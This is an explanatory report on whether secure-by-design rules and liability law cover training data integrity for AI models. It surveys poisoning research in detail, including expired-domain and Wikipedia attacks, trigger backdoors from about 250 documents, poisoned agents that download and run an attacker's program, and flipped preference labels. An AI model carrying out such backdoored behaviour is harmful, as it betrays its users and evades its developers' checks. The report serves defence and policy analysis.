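# Whether Secure-by-Design Regimes Cover Training Data Integrity for AI Models

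## What the terms mean and how coverage is tested

Secure by design is the policy that software makers should build security into a product from the start and take responsibility for their customers' security. It reverses the industry's old habit of shipping software, waiting for someone to find a weakness, and leaving customers to install the fix at their own expense. Training data integrity means that the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model has not been altered without authority, and that its content and labels are fit to learn from. How far secure-by-design rules protect training data integrity is unsettled, because the people who wrote them were mostly thinking about program code, and an attacker can change how a model behaves without touching any code. Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, addresses the same problem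 after an injury has happened.

### How a model learns from data

To make a camera recognise pedestrians, engineers no longer write out rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect a large number of images, and people attach a label to each one, or to each part of one: "pedestrian" here, "background" there. The model itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which usually start out random. Training then proceeds in small steps. The training software runs some images through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, computes a penalty that grows with the disagreement, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the penalty smaller. Over many repetitions the software is searching for weights w that make this average small:

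(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; w) the model's output for that image, L the penalty for disagreement, and n the number of examples. The formula compares the model's output with the label, not with the actual street, so training adjusts the weights to fit wrong labels in the same way as right ones. Large language models learn similarly, with the next word of the text as the label at first and people's ratings and preferences in later stages.

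Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, compared this with programming in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, people write source code, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs. For a neural network (the family of models that now dominates AI), the source code is mostly the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, together with an architecture that sets the network's rough structure. Training compiles the two into the finished network. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, observes that models "learn their decision logic from data", so anyone who can manipulate the data can also influence the logic.

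Learned behaviour, meaning what a model does because of its training data, is harder to inspect than code. A reviewer can in principle find a faulty line of code and correct it, but learned behaviour is spread across the weights, and the images responsible may be a handful among millions. Two models can have identical code and differ only in that one fails to detect people in certain clothes.

### Where secure by design came from

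The current policy began at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Jen Easterly, then its director, previewed three core principles in a speech in early 2023. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was that the burden of safety should never fall on the customer alone. CISA published the principles on 13 April 2023 in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a white paper written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. According to Wheeler's *Secure by Design* (2023), a revision in October expanded the paper from 14 pages to 36 but kept the same three principles. CISA announced that eight more agencies had added their names to the revision.

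The October version of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* sets out three principles for makers. The first is to take ownership of customer security outcomes, which means that a maker should measure itself mainly by how secure its customers are, and only secondarily by its own effort and spending. The second is to embrace "radical transparency and accountability", for instance by publishing complete records of the vulnerabilities in its products. The third is to build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals, which in practice means that senior executives, as well as technical staff, are responsible for product security.

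The engineering argument for secure by design is that many vulnerabilities come from a few root causes. A maker can often remove a whole class of them at once, for example by switching to a programming language that prevents common memory errors, while a customer can only patch individual vulnerabilities as they surface. The agencies admit that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop.

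They define secure by design as building products with reasonable safeguards to stop attackers from "gaining access to devices, data, and connected infrastructure". Because this definition concerns access, it does not obviously cover someone who corrupts a training dataset from outside, without entering any system.

The October revision added a paragraph extending the three principles to all AI systems, with the caveat that some practices may need modification. Lai and Spring, both CISA staff, likewise argue in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is simply a type of software system, though they concede that data management for AI has "important operational differences" from the norm for other software.

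Work on secure by design has continued since its first team left CISA. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reported that the agency was still arguing in September 2026 for removing recurring weaknesses at the source. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reported that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge, had left to continue the work outside government.

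### Two senses of integrity

Security professionals traditionally aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. In a March 2026 talk covered in SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that integrity has had the least attention. The term is also ambiguous. Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* (2025) distinguishes a narrow meaning, that nobody has tampered with the data in storage or in transit, from a broader one, that the data is correct and accurate from collection onwards, which even an honest mistake would breach.

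Training data is *unchanged* if nobody has altered it since some known point in time. It is *sound* if its content is true and harmless to learn from. Both conditions are needed because a correctly labeled image can also contain a faint pattern that a human reviewer would accept but that shifts what the model learns.

A cryptographic hash tests whether data has changed. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any size. Altering even one pixel of an image gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. The maker computes the hash of a dataset when it arrives, stores the result safely, and computes the hash again before training. If the two strings match, the dataset is the one that arrived. But a match doesn't show that the dataset was clean on arrival, and an image that was already poisoned will pass every later check.

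Digital signatures have the same limit. They show who approved the data, but not whether that person was right. According to the NSA sheet, content credentials, which are signed metadata on a media file's origin and editing, likewise do not by themselves show that the content is "true". Even a hash loses most of its usefulness for data crawled from the open web, because there is no original, curated version to compare against.

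Official definitions do not settle which sense of "integrity" a text uses. In a footnote to its advice on hashes, the sheet adopts a definition from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The glossary defines integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with an organisation's rules on how data items relate. For data being moved, integrity is the degree to which the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". Provenance covers where data came from and who has held it, lineage is the path it took and the changes made along the way, and pedigree is how its quality was assessed and how it was processed.

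All of these are records about data. The ODNI glossary has a separate entry for accuracy, which is whether a value correctly describes the real thing. Labeling a pedestrian "background" is therefore primarily a failure of accuracy, and it counts against integrity only indirectly, if somebody checked the labels and the pedigree shows the result. Yet the sheet that borrows this definition of integrity also says training data should be free of malicious and inaccurate material, which concerns the soundness of the data itself. A rule that requires only "integrity" could mean either the records or the soundness of the data.

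In this report, training data integrity covers both whether data gets from one point to another without meaningful change and whether it was true to begin with. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented under *The Age of Integrity*, objected that integrity concerns only the first, so garbage that arrives intact has integrity. His narrower definition is tidy and matches what engineers can verify, but it would leave the larger part of the training data problem without a name.

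### Guidance, duty and liability

Security texts differ as much in legal force as in subject matter. Guidance recommends measures but does not require them. The CISA white paper ends with a disclaimer that it "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document", and the terms of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* describe it as "voluntary and not legally binding". If a company signs the pledge but makes no progress, the pledge only encourages it to explain what it tried.

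A duty is a binding requirement on a named party to act in advance. Breaching it has a legal consequence even if no one is harmed. If the law required the maker of a camera system to check its labels before sale, a regulator could fine the maker for skipping the check even if the labels later proved to have no errors.

Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm after it occurs. An injured person may recover money because a product was unsafe, without showing that the maker broke a rule about training data, and even where no such rule exists. The prospect of liability may well lead makers to check their data, but it does not specify what they should check or how thoroughly. Liability also arises only once someone has suffered damage the law recognises and can connect it to the product.

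Easterly writes in Foreign Affairs that the United States has no enforceable baseline for software security and that software companies rarely face liability when security fails, which in her view makes unsafe design a rational business choice. Closing one of these gaps would leave the other open. Guidance can become an enforceable requirement or a basis for liability, for example when a government writes it into a purchasing contract or a court uses it as a measure of reasonable care.

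### Four questions and a traffic light

Whether a given text covers training data integrity comes down to four questions.

1. Does it include the matter? A text may reach stored data but not labels, or unauthorised changes but not data that was bad on arrival.
2. Whom does it bind? The candidates are the maker of the product, the supplier of the data, the firm that labelled it, and the organisation that uses the finished system. The NSA sheet, for one, addresses mainly organisations that use AI, and many of these never see the training data.
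3. Can anyone check compliance? A regulator can verify that a maker keeps hashes. Verifying that millions of images contain nothing harmful is another matter, and the NSA sheet itself calls the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" for which it is impractical to prescribe precise methods.
4. What follows from breach? The answer may be nothing, a lost contract, a fine, an order to withdraw the product, or damages to a victim.

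A text imposes a meaningful duty only if it gives a usable answer to all of these questions. In practice, a broad requirement that no one can check is close to guidance, and so is a precise requirement that carries no sanction.

The answers are easier to compare using a single example. A company makes a camera unit for street crossings and sells it to a city. A model inside the unit detects people on the crossing and keeps the traffic lights red while anyone is still on it. The model misses some pedestrians. One evening it misses a woman who is halfway across, the lights turn green, and a car injures her. The camera hardware works, the code runs as intended, and nobody has broken into the installed unit. The fault lies in the training data, and the example has three versions that differ in how it got there.

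In case A, an intruder broke into the maker's storage and altered the training images. In case B, an attacker put altered images on public web pages and the maker's own software later collected them, so there was no break-in. In case C, the images were genuine, but staff at a labelling contractor marked pedestrians as background, either because they were in a hurry or because they had taken bribes.

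| Case | Unchanged since the maker received it? | Sound? | Would a hash taken on receipt expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: altered in storage | No | No | Yes, if the intruder could not replace the hash as well |
| B: scraped from public pages | Yes | No | No |
| C: wrong labels from the contractor | Yes | No | No |

Only case A looks like the kind of incident that security professionals built their tools to handle. Case B is data poisoning, which means deliberately planting or altering training data to steer a model. Researchers have shown that this form of poisoning is cheap.

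Case C is hard to classify because the answer depends on motive, even though the labels and the injury could be identical either way. If the motive was a bribe, the case is poisoning by an insider who was authorized to open the files. If the cause was haste, there is no attacker, and the CISA white paper barely applies because it confines "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity.

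## How data poisoning works and how well it is detected

Someone who wants the crossing camera to miss pedestrians can tamper with its training in several ways, which require different kinds of access and leave different traces. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies such attacks in a way that is convenient for sorting the evidence.

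### What attackers control and what they want

For attackers who can change both training examples and their labels, the simplest method is label flipping, such as submitting a genuine photograph of a pedestrian tagged "background". When someone else does the labelling, attackers who control only the images have to rely on faint patterns in correctly labelled images, known as clean-label poisoning. This typically takes more poisoned examples, but Vassilev and colleagues consider it the more realistic threat.

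An attacker can also poison a model that the maker builds on, without touching the maker's own data. Developers commonly fine-tune a model that another company has trained, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. Researchers have found that backdoors in such models can survive fine-tuning, so a camera maker could inspect every image it owns and still sell a poisoned product.

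Attackers also differ in what they want the model to do.

| Aim | Effect on the crossing camera | Would an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | It misses pedestrians of all kinds | Usually, because the overall score drops |
| Targeted error | It misses a few people or scenes that the attacker chose | Only if the test includes them |
| Backdoor | It misses anyone who carries a particular sticker | Only if the test includes the sticker |

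A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a sticker. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment that Vassilev and colleagues count as the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker must usually also get the trigger in front of the finished system. If the system uses a street camera, the attacker can do this by walking past it with the sticker.

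NIST's taxonomy classifies targeted errors and backdoors as "integrity violations". The word "integrity" already has several meanings, and this use adds another, that the model does what its makers intended. The taxonomy also leaves out inaccuracy that no adversary caused, so it would not cover the wrong labels in case C if the contractor's staff were only in a hurry.

### Poisoning the public web

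For years, researchers studied how poisoned data affects a model and assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could insert such data.

One poisoning attack targets image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions. Publishers leave out the pictures for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

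To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) but not their captions. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted image 60% of the time.

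Attackers can also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. Because Wikipedia took its snapshots in a predictable order, an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents could be poisoned this way. They based the figure on past edit logs and made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below it. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

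They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain trick. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include hashes. Checking hashes can also discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing, but a strict check would still reject them.

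### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

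A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the total comes to:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens and the 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion, which gives these shares:

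420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

The number of poisoned documents stayed the same while their share of the data fell more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The NSA sheet on AI data security suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few, so that the model "forgets" them. But extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' main experiments. Continuing to train on clean data alone after the model had seen the poison helped somewhat by slowly weakening the backdoor.

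The result is limited because gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and models with 13 billion parameters are far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Nor should the figure of 250 be assumed to apply to every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed.

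### From a comment section to a working agent

Two studies from 2026 fill in parts of the chain that Souly and colleagues left open. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much planted text would get through the cleaning that developers already do. Their attacker posts comments on ordinary websites, which takes no purchase and no break-in. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the final training set as a product of three probabilities:

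P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 crawled pages. For the others, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with poisoned text in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through the published filters of an open training dataset. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final set has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software can do. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on live sites, so websites' own spam defences could make the real rate lower. They also tried advertisements, which did not work because the pages the crawler saves do not include the adverts' text.

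Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses web data, and kept every later stage clean, including safety training and practice at real command-line tasks. The models were trained as agents, which act on a computer, for instance by running commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice whenever it came across a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path.

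When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this on 92.7% of test prompts. That figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which makes the attack look more effective than a single-attempt rate would, but is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times a day. The models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters reached 51.9% and 13.1%.

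The attack was much weaker with less poison and a rarer trigger. When poison made up 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 short documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish every time they tried. Complicated behaviour that has to survive later training apparently needs much more poison than a simple malfunction, so 250 documents is a poor guide to how much a serious attack would need.

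The two 2026 papers report opposite effects of model size on how much poisoning survives later training. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand over another, and ordinary instruction training afterwards removed more of that preference in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse. A plausible reason is that the two groups studied different kinds of behaviour. Later training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which may pull a general preference back towards normal, but it contains nothing that would correct a false belief about one unusual trigger. Neither group tested models above 4 billion parameters, so the effect in the largest commercial models is still unknown.

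Poisoned data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a paper in Nature Medicine, researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models gave more harmful medical answers but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. A backdoor escapes testing because the tester does not know the trigger. This attack used no trigger, and the benchmarks still failed to detect it, presumably because their questions did not cover what the poison had changed.

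### Known incidents

Confirmed attacks outside the laboratory are few and rather different from these experiments. Vassilev and colleagues list three. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Somebody also submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to make it misclassify that family.

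All three systems kept learning from what strangers sent them after release, so the attackers could see the results and adjust. Poisoning a model before its release is slower and gives the attacker less feedback, and Vassilev and colleagues still call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world. But the short list of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor shows no sign until someone uses it, and even then the failure may look like an ordinary mistake.

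### What each defence can show

Provenance checks that use hashes and signatures detect only changes made after someone recorded the data. A hash completely defeats the expired-domain attack if the dataset's publisher took it before the domain changed owners, but it can't detect a planted comment that was already on the page when the crawler first arrived. Records of origin still help with planted comments, because a developer can use them to give less weight to pages where anyone may post. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as suspect.

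Anomaly filters look for training examples that differ statistically from the rest. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they work better when an attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data than against small, stealthy attacks. This is a serious weakness because an attack may need only a few hundred documents. If a filter catches 99% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through can plant 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. Their most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated a false fact, with none of the odd formatting that a filter could look for.

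Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed much of the cruder poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

Inspecting training data may not be enough to detect some poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a language model learned a secret response to a prompt although neither appeared in its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits from text that appears unrelated to them. A reviewer who read every line of that text would have no reason to reject it. The effect seems to depend on the two models sharing the same starting point, so it matters most to developers who train new models on the output of their old ones.

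**Certified defences.** These give a mathematical guarantee, within a bound. In the method called Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer splits the training data into separate subsets, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. An added poisoned image lands in only one subset, so it can corrupt only one vote. Switching a vote from "pedestrian" to "background" narrows the gap between them by two. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, then r poisoned images cannot change the outcome as long as:

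r < (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2

Suppose 250 models, each trained on a different 250th of the data, vote on whether there is a person on the crossing, and "pedestrian" wins by 170 to 80. With a gap of 90, 44 poisoned images could not have changed the result, whatever they contained. No other defence offers that kind of certainty. But the bound is small, and each model is less accurate because it learns from so little of the data. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 separately trained models, even if the vote were unanimous, which is hardly practical for a large language model. The guarantee also limits only the poison's influence and does not ensure that the answer is correct. If a contractor has mislabelled thousands of images, all 250 models may give the same wrong answer.

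Backdoor scanners examine the finished model. Some search for a small pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify any image containing it, since such a pattern is probably a planted trigger. Others train a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which can require training thousands of example models first. Most of these tools were designed for older kinds of image classifier and for triggers with a fixed shape. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A clean scan rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner was built to find.

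Behavioural tests, which run the model and check its answers, take the fewest resources of any detection method and are the easiest to fool. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean version, and never ran the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests. The NSA sheet advises operators to suspect an attack when performance changes abruptly and natural drift when it changes slowly. That may help with a system like Tay, but a backdoor present from the start produces no change to notice.

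Checking the model's output while it is in use works better, because it does not require finding the poison. The Nature Medicine team compared answers with a database of established medical relationships, which could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to the trade-press report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. This method only works in fields that have such a database. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what the software may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands, since a poisoned agent must run the attacker's command to do damage.

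### What a law could reasonably demand

A law could not sensibly require a maker to guarantee that its training data contains no poison, because nobody could verify the guarantee and an honest maker could break it without knowing. A numerical limit would be little better. A cap of 0.1% would have allowed 260 million poisoned tokens in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, about 600 times the number that was enough to compromise it.

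A secure-by-design regime could require model makers to keep hashes of their training data where an intruder in the main system cannot alter them. A regulator can check for these hashes in an afternoon, and makers have little excuse for not keeping them. Dataset publishers could be required to do the same for the images they list, with some allowance for images that change for harmless reasons.

For scraped data, the duty would have to concern the maker's process. The NSA sheet says developers should ideally be able to attest to their filtering methods and show evidence, such as test results, that they work. A law could make this measurable by requiring the maker to plant harmless test poison in a copy of its dataset, run its filters, and report how much they caught. A high score would not prove that the real data is clean, since attackers may use methods the test did not include, but a maker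 could not meet the requirement without testing its filters.

Makers who build on other companies' models depend on what those companies tell them. The NSA sheet proposes having suppliers certify that their data contained no *known* compromised material. That wording is realistic, but a supplier can satisfy it by never checking its data. A certificate would be more useful if it also stated what the supplier had checked and how.

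Vassilev and colleagues describe forensic methods that trace a discovered attack back to the training examples responsible. These methods work only if the training set has been kept. A duty to keep the data, or at least a reliable record of it, would also help an injured pedestrian's lawyers find out what went wrong.

No available test can rule out poisoning, so the most useful legal requirement may concern product design more than data. A law could require makers to design products on the assumption that the model may be compromised. For the crossing camera, that could mean a simple motion sensor that keeps the traffic lights red whenever something is moving on the crossing, whatever the model reports. An inspector could test the sensor without seeing any training images, and it would protect the woman on the crossing in cases A, B and C.

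## Labelling integrity and the rules on annotation

The mislabelled pedestrians in case C are a failure of labelling integrity, which is the correctness and trustworthiness of the tags, ratings and preferences that people or models attach to training data. Labelling integrity depends on a chain of companies and freelancers whom the maker of the finished product may never meet.

### What labels are now

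Class tags such as "pedestrian" are only one kind of label. Language models also learn from preference ratings, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same question. Doctors, lawyers and other specialists write answers for a model to imitate. They also write grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain so that a person or another model can score it. Developers also use models to produce labels because it is cheaper than paying people.

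A wrong class tag spoils one example, whereas a wrong line in a rubric affects every answer that anyone grades with it.

### From the instructions to the finished file

The camera maker writes the instructions for labelling pedestrians. The labelling firm passes them to its staff or to freelancers, a reviewer may check some of the work, and the firm sends back a file of labels. If the instructions define a pedestrian as a person on foot, an annotator who follows them carefully will tag wheelchair users as background.

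Honest labelling mistakes are common even in datasets that many researchers rely on. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change how models ranked against each other, which is reassuring for researchers who compare models. But a camera maker needs the actual miss rate, and a test set with 3% wrong labels can't reliably distinguish a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians from one that misses 2%. If the same contractor labelled the training and test images under the same bad instructions, the test would count a missed wheelchair user as a correct answer.

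Annotators may also hand the work to a language model without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an existing summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used keystroke records and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30% among workers given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. Summarising suits language models unusually well, so the rate for other tasks in 2023 may have been lower. But models have improved greatly since then, and the temptation to use them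 has presumably grown.

A bribed annotator needs no technical skill, and each false label looks like a slip.

An intruder at a labelling firm could change many labels at once. Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in April 2026, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The attack came through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The reports describe exposed data and training methods, not altered labels. But because three competing developers bought from Mercor, an intruder able to rewrite its files might have affected several companies'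 models.

The legal consequences for Mercor have had little to do with whether its labels are right. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counted at least seven class actions based on privacy and labour law. The plaintiffs' allegations include that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Dina reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation.

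If lawmakers required labelling firms to look for undisclosed AI use, they would push firms towards the kind of monitoring that workers are challenging in these lawsuits, because keystroke records are one of the few ways to detect such use.

### Corrupted preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

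P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, for example, its predicted chance of being preferred is 88%. Training raises the score of the answer the annotator chose relative to the other. If the annotator swaps the label, training raises the relative score of the worse answer.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises an attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator flips preference labels so that the model writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a trigger word. The paper also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which small amounts of poisoned preference data had disproportionately large effects. The models often reacted to variations of the trigger that were absent from the training data, so a search for one exact phrase could miss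 the problem.

Estimates of how much corruption an attacker needs differ widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1–5% for several earlier attacks. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models express a negative view of AI unprompted, and succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but this only partly affected the text they generated.

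Part of the gap probably comes from how the attackers chose which labels to target. The 0.3% result relied on calculating which labels would do the most damage, which a freelancer who sees one pair at a time could hardly do. The attacks also had different aims. Still, if 0.5% of the labels is ever enough, one person in a team of 200 sharing the work equally supplies that many.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that flipping preferences has a less predictable effect than tampering with numerical rewards. It also notes that preference data is noisy even without an attacker, because the comparisons are hard and annotators systematically differ. This noise makes deliberate flips hard to spot. A reviewer can check whether an image contains a pedestrian, but there is often no correct answer to which of two responses is better.

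### What agreement between annotators shows

Labelling firms often give the same items to two people and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, so researchers use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose annotators A and B each tag 1,000 image patches:

| | B: pedestrian | B: background | Total |
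|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A: background | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 patches, or 96%. But each calls 90% of the patches background, so two people tagging at random at those rates would already agree this often:

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82

Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

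κ = (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so many projects would accept 0.78. Suppose that 50 of the 880 patches that both annotators called background show wheelchair users, whom the instructions left out. Kappa is still 0.78, but if the 120 patches that at least one annotator tagged all show people, then 170 patches show people and both annotators missed 29% of them.

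Two bribed annotators who agree to tag everyone in a certain uniform as background, and copy each other on everything else, would have a kappa of 1, the maximum. Annotators who secretly consult the same language model may also agree more than honest ones, since the 2023 follow-up on crowd workers found that model-assisted answers were good but homogeneous.

| Fault | Does a second annotator expose it? | What else could |
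|---|---|---|
| Honest slip | Usually | Review of a random sample |
| Bad instructions | Not if both follow them | Test images labelled by people outside the project |
| Undisclosed AI use | Not if both use similar models | Keystroke records |
| Bribery | Only if the second person is honest | Reviewers from another firm, chosen at random |
| Intrusion after the review | No | A hash taken when the reviewer approves the file |

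### China's rules on annotation

China regulates annotation more directly than the EU, whose AI Act lists it as one of several data-preparation steps. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are binding and have applied since August 2023. Under Article 8, a provider that uses manual tagging to develop generative AI must write clear, specific and workable tagging rules, assess the quality of the tagging, check its accuracy by sampling, and train the taggers. Article 7 also requires providers to take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. Both articles apply to the provider of the AI service, so a provider that hires a contractor presumably remains responsible.

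Inspectors can require a provider to explain its data sources and labelling rules. Penalties come from other Chinese laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

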